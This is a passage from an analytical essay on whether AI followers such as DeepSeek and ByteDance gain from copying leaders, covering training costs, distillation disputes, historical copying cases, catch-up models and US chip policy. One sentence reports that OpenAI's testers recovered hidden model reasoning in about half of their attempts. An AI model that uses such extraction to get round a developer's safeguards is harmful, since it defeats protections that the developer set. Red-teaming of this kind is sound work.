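R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek collected several thousand of R1-Zero's correct answers, had people and V3 rewrite them in a readable style, and used them to start a new round of training. After more reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained the base model on about 800,000 examples, including 600,000 reasoning problems that the improved model had solved. It then did another round of reinforcement learning.

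### What the published costs leave out

DeepSeek's cost figures multiply the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: everything after pre-training | 124,000 | $248,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: producing the training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: its own training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

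V3's $5.576 million total covers only the official training of the published model. It excludes earlier research and the experiments that DeepSeek used to choose the model's design and data. It also can't include the cost of training the R1-series model that helped to train V3, because DeepSeek lists only 5,000 chip-hours for all of V3's post-training, a twentieth of what R1-Zero needed.

DeepSeek published R1's total of $294,000 in September 2025, in the peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature*. It was the company's first estimate of R1's cost, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The figure excludes the cost of V3, on which R1 depends, and of the preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Neither total covers salaries.

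In January 2025, many people compared V3's $6 million training cost with the billions that American companies spend, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. That month, Amodei objected in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this compared the cost of one training run with the spending of whole companies. He wrote that his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He also cited a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, though he couldn't confirm it. V3 was trained on 2,048 chips, about 4% of that number.

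### Invention, published methods and the example of o1

Some of V3's efficiency came from published work. The mixture-of-experts design was several years old. The French company Mistral had released a well-known open-weight example in late 2023, with 46.7 billion weights, 13 billion of them in use at a time (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025). DeepSeek developed the compressed attention and the method for balancing experts itself. Amodei, who had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor, called its work on V3 "genuine and impressive".

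GRPO has a similar history. DeepSeek researchers published it in early 2024, months before o1-preview, as a simpler form of a method that OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. DeepSeek did build on the leader's work, but OpenAI had published that work long before the race to build reasoning models, and DeepSeek could have used it however fast OpenAI moved in 2024.

The release of o1 showed that reinforcement learning could produce a much better reasoner, and Amodei says R1 "essentially replicates" o1. But DeepSeek couldn't learn the method from o1. It tried grading each step of the reasoning and using a search technique from the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and neither worked well enough. Reinforcement learning also failed on DeepSeek's models with 7 and 16 billion weights, which began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. It succeeded only on larger models.

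Amodei considers R1 much less interesting than V3 as engineering. A comment under *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of his essay on the forum LessWrong, asks whether he was playing down R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test thought more important than R1. The team has a point if OpenAI kept its method secret, because R1-Zero then publicly demonstrated to everyone else that reinforcement learning alone could work. DeepSeek had copied an idea and then spread a working method for carrying it out. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, says in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1.

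### The dispute over OpenAI's outputs

Soon after R1 came out, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees during peer review for *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models.

DeepSeek acknowledges a less direct link in the paper. It says it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models. The base model may therefore have picked up some of those models' knowledge. DeepSeek says it didn't include such text on purpose.

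DeepSeek's denial that it trained R1 on OpenAI's examples is believable but unproven. Nobody outside the company can check it directly, because DeepSeek hasn't published the training data. DeepSeek was still more open than most AI companies, and the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* that it "basically showed its hand". Sun calls the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication" in the *Nature* article that Scientific American reprinted. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed DeepSeek's paper, couldn't rule out that the company had used OpenAI's examples, but thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 showed that it probably hadn't needed them.

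The dates also support DeepSeek's account. V3's pre-training data ends in July 2024, two months before o1-preview, so any OpenAI text in it came from older models, which were much weaker at this kind of reasoning. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on a small Alibaba model released in August 2024, which can't have been trained on o1's reasoning either. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions.

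Copying directly from o1 would also have been difficult because o1 showed users its final answers but not its full reasoning. But it may still have been possible, since in 2026 OpenAI's own testers could recover hidden reasoning from its models in about half of their attempts before the company tightened its defences.

On this evidence, output from OpenAI's older models probably helped V3 a little, as it helped anyone who trained on the recent web, and R1's reasoning probably came mostly from DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning. Anthropic's reports that DeepSeek collected Claude's answers on a large scale in 2026 make DeepSeek's denial somewhat harder to trust, but those reports concern other models and a later period.

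### Chips and falling costs

DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on Nvidia's H800, a chip that American companies could legally sell to China until October 2023. Amodei thinks DeepSeek probably got its H800s before the ban. The 50,000 chips in the report he cites also included H20s, which were still legal, and H100s, which had never been legal to export to China, so DeepSeek could have obtained them only through smuggling. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls.

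Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may have accelerated Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. Amodei replies that DeepSeek wasn't that short of chips, since 50,000 would put it within a factor of two or three of the main American companies. That figure comes from an unconfirmed report, and Amodei has long campaigned for tighter controls. Whichever view is right, DeepSeek's chip supply is little evidence about racing, because it depended on Nvidia making the chips and someone selling them, not on how quickly OpenAI improved its models.

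Amodei attributes V3's low cost to training becoming cheaper for everyone. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year. American models of V3's type were roughly a year old by then, so an equally good model should have cost a quarter as much. He thinks V3 was also weaker than those models, by about the difference that halving the training budget would make. On these estimates, an eighth of the American cost would be normal.

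At $5.6 million, V3 would be on this trend if the American models had cost about $45 million. If they had cost $30 million, the trend would predict about $3.8 million, and V3 would have cost more than expected. Amodei concludes that V3 was on trend "at best", and that it was novel because a Chinese company was the first to show the expected saving.

Both numbers in this argument are Amodei's guesses, and a breakthrough in cheap training would have weakened his case for export controls. But the argument doesn't need precise numbers to show that V3's cost was less surprising than it looked. It doesn't show who found the savings, though. Costs fall because many developers find better methods, and DeepSeek had found several of its own.

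### The price of copying a skill

The clearest evidence that copying a skill takes fewer resources than finding it comes from DeepSeek's experiment with two copies of a 32-billion-weight Alibaba model. DeepSeek trained one copy by reinforcement learning and the other to imitate R1. The imitator did better on other tests as well as the mathematics test described earlier.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Imitating R1 | R1 itself |
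|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The imitator did better with much less work. The other copy went through more than 10,000 training steps, each using 512 of its own answers, so it had to generate over five million answers. The imitator generated none and instead trained on about 800,000 existing answers, going through them two or three times. Those answers contained about 4.3 billion tokens, less than the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimated.

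DeepSeek's costs show a similar difference. The company spent $10,000 on chip time to produce the examples, a twentieth of what it spent on R1-Zero, where the skill first appeared. The $10,000 doesn't include training the student model, and producing the examples required a teacher model that already worked.

The teacher model here was DeepSeek's own. A company copying o1 would have had to buy answers without the full reasoning, which was the most useful part.

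The benefit of copying also depends on how good the follower's own model is. R1-Zero, which was trained from V3's much larger base by reinforcement learning alone, beat the distilled model on the 2024 AIME. A company with a base as strong as V3's has less need to copy another model's reasoning. DeepSeek's experiment is good evidence that distillation takes little compute, but it also makes it more plausible that R1 didn't depend on distillation.

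### Whether a faster OpenAI would have meant an earlier R1

R1 supports the claim that a capable follower can reproduce a known result within months. DeepSeek was unusually well prepared, since it had a strong base model, its own method of reinforcement learning and thousands of chips. A company without these might have produced nothing comparable from the same news about o1.

The case is less helpful for testing premise 3, that a leader's extra speed passes mostly to the follower. If OpenAI had released o1-preview six months earlier, in March 2024, a follower that always needs four months would have released R1 in July 2024. But V3 didn't exist yet, and by Amodei's account DeepSeek trained it only in November and December. DeepSeek could have used its older V2, which did improve with reinforcement learning, but the result would probably have been weaker than R1. An equally good R1 would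 therefore have arrived less than six months sooner, unless o1's example had also made DeepSeek finish V3 faster. For this advance, *p*, the follower's gain as a share of the leader's, was probably below one, but we can't tell whether it was above one half.

We also can't tell from R1 what share of DeepSeek's progress came from copying. Without o1, R1 might have come out a few weeks later or a year later, depending on how committed DeepSeek already was to training its models this way. The case is consistent with both Gan's estimate that 80% of a follower's progress comes from the leader and a much lower figure.

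The timing also made o1 unusually easy to match. Companies had only just begun spending on this kind of reinforcement learning, and Amodei writes that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He guessed that R1 had been very cheap to produce once V3 existed, and DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000, which confirmed his guess. For a short time, several companies could match the leader at a cost most of them could easily afford.

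This partly supports Arbel and Tokson's argument that o1 shifted the competition from chips to algorithms. But Amodei expected the opportunity to close quickly as companies increased their spending. SemiAnalysis estimated that post-training would take over half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by late 2026, which suggests that chips soon mattered again. R1 is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a follower can reproduce an advance that costs the leader billions.

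### DeepSeek's later models

According to *Assembly of Experts*, DeepSeek had released six models with V3's architecture by mid-2025, including a March update of V3 and a May model for proving mathematical theorems. Its next major model, V4, didn't appear until April 2026, fifteen months after R1. V4 introduced new efficiency methods, which counts against the idea that DeepSeek only copies.

V4's strengths and weaknesses resemble R1's. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro came close to the best American model in mathematics competitions but fell far behind in PortBench, the private test of rewriting software. DeepSeek had named software engineering as a weakness of R1 and expected to fix it in a later version. Checking a large program takes much longer than checking the answer to a mathematics problem, which slows reinforcement learning. V4's result suggests that matching the leader is harder where each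 attempt takes more time and compute, as one would expect from Amodei's argument.

None of DeepSeek's models has led Epoch AI's general index. DeepSeek may be better at reproducing advances than at making them, or it may have the ideas but lack the computing power to test them at full scale. The shortage of Huawei chips that its chief executive described in 2026 fits the second explanation.

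## Whether a copier can overtake

DeepSeek matched o1 within months but has never held the lead. That is more reassuring to people who fear that a rival will take the lead, a fear President Trump expressed when he said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in the Hindustan Times article), than to people who fear that a rival will acquire dangerous capabilities, because a copier can acquire them without ever leading.

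### When second place is enough

Some capabilities become dangerous at a fixed level. One example is finding serious flaws in widely used software and turning them into working attacks. A government with a model that can do this can break into a hospital's network, even if a better model exists elsewhere.

In the British and American tests of July 2026, the best American models gained full control through about 20 of 41 browser flaws, and Kimi K3 through none. If Chinese developers are seven months behind in this skill, one of their models will match the American result in about February 2027. China will then have this capability even though it will still be seven months behind.

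The leader's head start helps only if defenders use it. Suppose a new American model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and the companies responsible repair 100 a month. A rival that gets an equally good model after seven months finds 300 flaws still open. It would find 600 if it caught up after four months, and none if it took ten. Real defenders would probably do worse, because many organisations install repairs late.

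AI Under Heaven predicts that America will stay ahead for as long as Chinese laboratories copy it. The article calls better hacking tools the "real danger" of distillation, and notes that Taiwan recorded an average of 2.6 million Chinese cyberattacks a day in 2025.

Other dangers do depend on who is ahead, so it matters for them whether a copier can overtake. For example, a country with the second-best system for planning air combat may lose to the country with the best.

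### Why copying may keep a copier behind

A follower can't copy an advance that nobody has made, so in Gan's equation it can pass the leader only through its own research. Epoch AI describes three ways a follower can keep up, and it likewise thinks that only one of them, finding better methods first, gives the follower a chance of passing the leader.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares how far developers trailed their best rival in each leaderboard category with how much their next models improved. For each extra point of deficit, the next model gained about 0.48 points more. By itself, this pattern would roughly halve a deficit with every release but never turn it into a lead. It isn't clear evidence of copying, because developers gained most where they themselves were weak and less where only their strongest rival was unusually good. They may instead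 have been fixing their own weaknesses.

Copying may also weaken the research a follower would need to get ahead. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, made this argument in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said people often put China one or two years behind, but the real gap was between originality and imitation. If that didn't change, China would "always be only a follower".

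Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result. He thought weaker model design and training doubled the compute required, and weaker use of data doubled it again. Many Chinese companies had adopted the design of Meta's Llama, which he thought was two generations behind the frontier in efficiency. DeepSeek instead spent months turning a young researcher's idea into its compressed form of attention.

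DeepSeek has since produced several original methods without taking the lead, so originality isn't enough. Liang said in the same interview that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

### ByteDance's decision

In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, told its AI laboratory, Seed, why it would not distil rivals' models. According to a paraphrase in the Chinese technology publication LatePost, translated by AI Under Heaven, he argued that distillation merely reproduces what Claude can already do, so ByteDance could at best keep closing the gap, but "it will be difficult to truly surpass". He also told staff not to use "others' output to achieve short-term leaderboard rankings", according to Reuters' *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*.

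The policy began much earlier. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises a Chinese report based on anonymous insiders. In 2023 some ByteDance engineers used OpenAI's models to generate data for research on a small model. That April the company began checking such use, and it soon banned the outputs from its training data. Later it compared its models' answers with GPT's, partly to catch workers who had secretly used GPT to write training examples.

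Seed's researchers asked for an exception at least three times:

- After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some wanted to add answers from leading American models to Seed's training data.
- Around the end of 2025, American laboratories were installing Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies couldn't buy. Supporters of distillation argued that better data could make up for weaker chips.
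- After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, they proposed distilling only open-weight models. ByteDance could run these on its own servers, without fake accounts and with less legal risk.

Zhang rejected the compromise over open-weight models too. Seed may still distil ByteDance's own models.

His motives are in dispute. People close to the company told The Information that one reason was its troubled history with the American government over TikTok. The Chinese report's sources said TikTok carried "almost zero" weight. The original rule dates from 2023, which supports the Chinese report's sources on that rule, but politics could still have influenced the stricter 2026 version.

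Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training at ByteDance, gave a more technical reason not to distill in a speech on 3 December, printed in IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026). If a team adds several trillion tokens of good distilled data during post-training, the model improves quickly, but the team can no longer tell whether its pre-training was any good. For example, two pre-training methods might lead to final scores of 50 and 60. If distilled data lifts both to about 80, the team can't see which method was better and may carry the worse one into its next model. Zhu also expects distillation to lose value as models do more of their reasoning in internal calculations rather than readable text.

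ByteDance's own research has produced some methods that others use. Zhu said the company found a way in late 2024 to widen the flow of information between a model's layers, which made one type of model learn 1.8 times as fast. DeepSeek developed the idea further and used it in V4.

The decision seems to have hurt ByteDance so far. In August its chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff that leading foreign models had pulled further ahead of the company's language models in the first half of 2026, according to IT之家's *字节跳动 CEO 梁汝波称坚持自研大语言模型、接受短期落后* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation have overtaken ByteDance. In November Zhang told staff that matching OpenAI and Anthropic would take until 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg report in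 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動拚AI代理賽道 擬推出類似Meta Muse的AI助手*.

ByteDance can afford to wait because it earns money from other products. It plans to invest up to $70 billion and is training a model with up to 10 trillion weights, more than three times as many as Kimi K3, according to Reuters' *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports*.

Comparing ByteDance with its rivals doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. Zhang also blamed a shortage of data, saying that Seed's pre-training collection was several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the top American companies, but Zhu put the difference between American and Chinese companies at only severalfold. In video generation, where ByteDance has an enormous amount of data, its models compete with the best in the world. ByteDance's decision not to copy will succeed only if its later language models overtake those of companies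 that kept copying, and it is too early to know whether they will.

### Soviet computers and chips

The Soviet Union is the usual example of a country that copied and stayed behind. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964 and began delivering them the next year. In the late 1960s the Soviet government and its East European allies decided to build a compatible family of machines, the Unified System. *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (Davis and Goodman, 1978) describes the project. One of the main attractions of compatibility was the large stock of programs already written for IBM's machines.

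The first Soviet model went into production around 1972, about seven years after IBM's first deliveries. By then IBM had moved on to the System/370, announced in 1970. Soviet equivalents followed in the late 1970s, so after two generations of copying the lag was about as long as before.

Soviet chip makers copied American chips. AI Under Heaven takes an example from Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), in which a Soviet official gave engineers a smuggled Texas-made chip and told them to copy it "one-for-one, without any deviations". Miller also describes a 1985 CIA study, which found that Soviet copies of Intel and Motorola processors regularly appeared about five years after the originals.

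Copying did take engineers away from original work. The Soviet Union had capable designers, including Sergei Lebedev, who designed the BESM-6, a fast machine for its time, and opposed the decision to follow IBM. But we can't tell how Soviet computers would have fared without copying, because original designs would have needed the same factories. Those factories struggled to make reliable chips in large numbers, and Western governments restricted sales of the equipment they needed. As with the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union could get plans more easily than it could build the industry to use them.

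### From imitation to leadership

Samsung, the South Korean electronics company, also copied American chips and became the leader. It entered the market for memory chips in 1983 with a 64-kilobit chip, using a design bought from the American company Micron. According to Linsu Kim's *Imitation to Innovation* (1997), Samsung was about four years behind the leaders with that chip, two years behind with a 256-kilobit chip in 1984 and one year behind with a 1-megabit chip in 1986. It drew level in the early 1990s, and by 1993 it sold more memory chips than any other company.

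Samsung used imitation to learn. It set up teams in California and South Korea to develop its next designs, and it kept building factories through years of losses. Each generation of memory chips needed new production lines, so older companies had to reinvest too. Samsung could also buy the equipment that Western governments denied to the Soviet Union. Both Samsung and the Soviet Union copied, so copying alone can't explain why only the Soviet Union stayed behind.

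Copying can free compute for original research. Suppose a follower has 20 units of compute, and reproducing the leader's latest advances takes 15 units by trial and error but only five by copying. Copying leaves the follower 15 units for its own research instead of five. Supporters of distillation at Seed made much the same case. They wanted to use outputs from American models to find approaches that already worked, and save scarce compute by not exploring every path. This helps a company get ahead only if it uses the saved compute to pursue new ideas. AI Under Heaven quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said that some Chinese laboratories distilled from Claude "just to be fast", instead of building their own infrastructure.

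The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo defends imitation on different grounds in an interview translated by CSET, the Georgetown research centre that Toner heads. He accepts that R1 was not a breakthrough "from 0 to 1", but thinks development "from 1 to 100" may have more impact. He may be right about economic benefits, since a country that uses second-best AI in all its factories could gain more than one with the best model and few users. But it still wouldn't have the frontier model.

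### When a follower leapfrogs

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a follower can overtake the leader. In its basic model, two firms compete for a single patent. The firm with more accumulated research is more likely to make the discovery, and the loser gets nothing.

If the leader can see the follower's every move and respond at once, even a tiny head start may be enough to win. The follower expects the leader to match any extra effort, so it gives up, and the leader can then slow down. Competition lasts when the follower could get ahead before the leader responds, or could do so through a lucky discovery.

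Suppose a project takes ten units of work and the leader has already done three. Each firm normally does one unit a month but can double its pace at extra cost. If both firms double their pace at once, the leader finishes in three and a half months and the follower in five. If only the follower speeds up because the leader doesn't notice, the follower catches up after three months and finishes two months before the leader. The follower can therefore take the lead only if it hides its extra effort for more than three months.

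Unlike a patent race, the AI race also rewards companies that come second. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba can all sell models that are months behind, so a small American lead doesn't make them give up, and they could still benefit from a leader's mistake or a lucky discovery of their own.

Today's Chinese companies could take their rivals by surprise, but that doesn't seem likely because they release their models quickly and often publish the weights. A secret government project would be harder to see, as would rapid progress inside an American company that keeps its best models in-house for months.

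A follower might also find a better method first. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute could push developers towards risky ideas that would save a lot of compute if they worked. Richer companies may prefer proven methods, because a failed training run costs them many times more. But the transformer, reasoning models and the rules for predicting how performance grows with compute all came from Google and OpenAI. Developers need compute to test whether an idea works at large scale, and some ideas help large models more than small ones.

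### The shortage of compute

Compute is the condition that Chinese developers most clearly fail to meet. Samsung could match its rivals' spending on factories, but in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax and Zhipu also used much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they still had to pay for research despite copying.

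Gan calculates that equal compute would let a follower six months behind catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. To overtake a leader that kept going at full speed, the follower would still need better methods or more compute than the leader.

Closing a tenfold compute gap takes years even if the follower's compute grows much faster than the leader's. If the leader's compute doubles every six months and the follower's every four, the gap halves each year and the follower catches up after about 40 months. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and China's difficulties in making chips. It is less certain about the longer run.

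This obstacle is much smaller between the largest American companies, which can all buy the best chips. They already overtake one another every few weeks or months. Someone who fears one of these companies can't assume it will stay in second place just because it copies the leader.

### Automated research and a small lead

Automated AI research could turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, the developer with the best system progresses fastest, and its next system speeds up its progress further.

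Gan's longer model includes this feedback. Its capability scale runs from 0%, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 100%, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that research with the same compute is ten times as fast at the end of the scale as at the start. Compute also doubles every six months. At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and three months to cover the second.

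Solving Gan's equations for a follower that starts six months behind gives these results:

| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −6% | 6 | 6.0 months |
| 6 | 10% | 0% | 10 | 5.9 months |
| 12 | 29% | 11% | 19 | 5.7 months |
| 15 | 49% | 20% | 30 | 5.4 months |
| 18 | 100% | 36% | 64 | 4.9 months |

The follower ends up slightly closer in time but about eleven times as far behind in capability. The follower government's best AI could automate most programming, while the leader's would be better than every human scientist. But if the leader stopped at month 18, the follower would catch up in about nine and a half months.

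These results depend on two strong assumptions. The first is the tenfold speed-up, which Gan chose for the scenario and did not measure. The second is that the follower learns more as the gap grows, regardless of how much it can absorb. If the follower relied on its own research from the start, it would not quite reach 0% by month 18, so a limit on what it can absorb would leave it much further behind than the table shows.

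For automation to lengthen its lead, the leader also needs to keep the benefits from its rival. In *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* (Into Asia), Zhang Chi, who worked at Seed from 2025 to 2026, discusses how common Anthropic's Claude Code has become. If Chinese researchers can use American tools, they get some of the speed-up too, without copying anything. To prevent this, the leader has to reserve its best systems for its own use, and so loses sales.

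There was little sign in 2026 that the feedback was strong enough to separate leaders from followers. Epoch AI wrote in April that the gains from using AI in research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected that to change within a few years. China's steady lag is consistent with weak feedback. However, Zhang Chi thinks the gap with the best American laboratories is widening, and ByteDance's chief executive said its own gap had widened. Automated research could be widening these gaps, but so could chips and data.

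### Copying a system that improves itself

Automated research could also help the follower if it obtained the system that does the research. AI Under Heaven suggests that if a Chinese laboratory distilled an American system capable of improving itself, China would never need to copy the United States again.

That assumes a distilled copy would be good enough. A student model trained on the original's outputs may write code nearly as well but be worse at choosing which experiments to run. Stolen weights would avoid this problem, since the thief would have the same system.

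Self-improving AI may also rely on sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have, according to researchers at Chinese laboratories cited in the Hindustan Times article. Such a system would have to launch thousands of experiments, measure the results reliably and train new models on large clusters of chips. Zhu's argument about lost feedback supports this, because a laboratory that can't tell which of its methods work would struggle to tell an automated researcher what to improve. But an AI system that can do research might help build the missing tools, so this weakness could be temporary.

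A follower that had the leader's system would still be short of chips. It would do research at only 13% to 32% of the leader's speed, depending on which of the earlier estimates of its compute is right, so a leader that kept going would pull ahead again.

Even at 13%, the follower's research at the top of Gan's scale would be almost four times as fast as the leader's was at the start. The follower could keep improving even with nothing more to copy. If the leader paused after such a theft, the follower would already be level and would immediately take the lead.

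## Whether leakage defeats the purpose of racing

Racing may be worthwhile even if a follower learns most of what it knows from the leader, depending on what the racers want from a lead and whether they could get it another way.

### If the rival would get there anyway

Some supporters of racing expect the feared actor to reach any important capability through its own research. If that actor would get there at about the same date whatever the leader does, racing gives it almost nothing, so *p*, the follower's gain as a share of the leader's, is close to zero. The leader may as well arrive first.

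Even if a rival would reach a capability anyway, it could take much longer on its own. In the worked example from Gan's equation, the follower's own research runs at about 20% of the leader's speed, so progress that takes the leader one year would take the follower five years alone. If the follower had a tenth of the leader's compute, its speed would be 32% on Gan's assumptions, and the same progress would take about three years. Real delays would be shorter, because the follower's research speeds up as it adds chips. But defenders can do a lot with an extra year or two, so it matters if racing takes that time away. The objection that the rival would get there anyway is strongest for capabilities it has almost reached already.

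To settle the question, someone would have to observe a follower that kept its chips but lost access to the leader's outputs, staff and results. The closest case is ByteDance, which gave up distillation and fell behind. But it also hired a senior Google researcher and could see what its rivals' models did.

### If the leader wants time to pause

In the worked example, doubling the leader's speed eventually adds less than a month to the calendar lag but increases the catch-up time by about five months, from 12 months to 17. Someone who wants time to study a dangerous model before a rival has one could reasonably care only about the catch-up time.

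In the worked example, a leader that does two years' work in one and then stops can pause for about four months longer, but it loses twelve months of preparation. This benefits safety research only if a month during the pause achieves more than three times as much as a month before it.

Gan's longer model implies a ratio of about two. It assumes that a pausing leader moves its research chips into safety, which raises safety's share of compute from 5% to 55%, that returns to safety compute diminish, and that stronger models don't make safety research more productive. If many dangers appear only in the strongest models, or if those models can do much of the safety research themselves, the ratio could exceed three and racing to an early pause would make sense. The case for racing therefore depends on how much more researchers learn from the finished model than from its weaker predecessors. It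 also requires the leader to pause, since a leader that keeps racing never uses its catch-up time.

### If the leader's advantage is in chips or deployment

Methods spread more easily than chips do. Anthropic cites an analysis estimating that the chips Huawei produces will provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argues that a lead in compute also becomes a lead in algorithms, because developers need chips to run the experiments that produce better algorithms. A leader that races by building data centres may therefore keep more of its gains than one that relies on new methods.

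Chips still reach the rival, though by different routes. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that American developers can use only about ten times as much as Chinese ones. It attributes the difference to approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for Chinese front companies, and cloud services that rent out American chips. According to IFP, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand.

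A lead in deploying AI in offices, factories and armed forces takes time to copy, but the country with the best model doesn't automatically have that lead. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. That gives a country reason to use existing models well, but little reason to train the next one sooner.

A lead in compute or deployment protects the leader more against dangerous uses of AI that need many chips, such as large-scale weapons research, than against those that need far fewer, such as a cyberattack.

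### Slowing the follower

A leader can also try to reduce leakage. Gan calculates how three changes to the follower would affect the time it needs to catch a leader that has stopped advancing. Lower diffusion represents better security at the leading companies, and the other two changes represent chip controls. The last two columns use the simpler constant-speed equation.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time, Gan's longer model | Simple equation, at once | Simple equation, long run |
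|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Diffusion rate halved | 14.9 months | 16.4 months | 24.0 months |
| Own research a quarter slower | 13.5 months | 13.8 months | 14.2 months |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 months | not in this equation | not in this equation |

Gan's gains of 2.9, 1.5 and 1.3 months look small because the leader halts on the day the change takes effect. The follower is still only six months behind at that point, so the change affects only the final catch-up. If the leader keeps advancing, the gap widens. With diffusion halved, the calendar lag eventually doubles to 12 months and the catch-up time to 24. After one year, the catch-up time would already be about 21 months.

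Slower growth also takes time to matter. Gan assumes that the follower's research capacity doubles every year. If it doubled only every two years, the follower would have half as much capacity after two years as Gan assumes.

In the simple equation, halving the leaks helps the leader more than doubling its own speed. Halving them also delays the feared actor's progress, whereas racing speeds it up. But Gan doesn't estimate what any of these changes would cost or whether a government could achieve them.

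Whether security or chip controls are the better choice depends on the follower. Gan shows that, for small changes, cutting the follower's own research by 1% adds 1% of the calendar lag to the catch-up time, while cutting diffusion by 1% adds 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If the lag is really eight months and the catch-up time is still twelve, a 10% cut in the follower's own research adds 0.8 months and a 10% cut in diffusion adds 0.4. If the lag is four months, the research cut adds 0.4 months and the diffusion cut adds 0.8.

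IFP hopes for larger gains. It puts the American lead at about eight months, with a tenfold advantage in compute. These figures differ slightly from those behind its distillation estimate. Tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment could raise the compute advantage to well over a hundredfold and add "several months" to the lead. Stopping distillation could add about seven more, according to an estimate from the American AI industry, which has an interest in the answer. IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case. Anthropic hopes for a similar lead of 12 to 24 months, which would mean that China got the equivalent of a 2028 American model in 2029 or 2030.

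The total is arithmetically plausible, since a further tenfold advantage in compute is worth about 11 months at the growth rate implied by IFP's earlier estimate, and 8 + 7 + 11 makes 26. But adding the gains probably counts some of them twice. IFP says that chip controls make distillation less useful, because a small student model learns less from a large teacher. If controls have already reduced what Chinese developers gain from distillation, stopping it will add fewer than seven months.

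### What Washington did in 2026

American policy moved toward both looser and tighter chip controls during the year. In January the government eased its licensing rules for two powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It began to review sales to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, where before it had refused them by default. That month the House of Representatives also voted 369 to 22 to restrict remote access to controlled chips, but the Senate hadn't passed the bill by May.

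The government then turned to distillation. In April the White House's science and technology office published a memo on it. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies whose distillation amounts to theft, writing that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which American firms may not sell controlled goods without a licence. On 16 November Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. These include the rule on renting chips abroad, which addresses the route Moonshot allegedly used for Kimi K3.

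Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* explains why the government might succeed where companies haven't. When a company bans fraudulent accounts, the distiller opens new ones within hours and loses almost nothing. Government penalties would give it more to lose. The article proposes first putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, then barring American cloud companies from renting them chips for training, and cutting them off from the American financial system only if they continue. Each penalty would come with conditions for lifting it, to give the companies a reason to stop.

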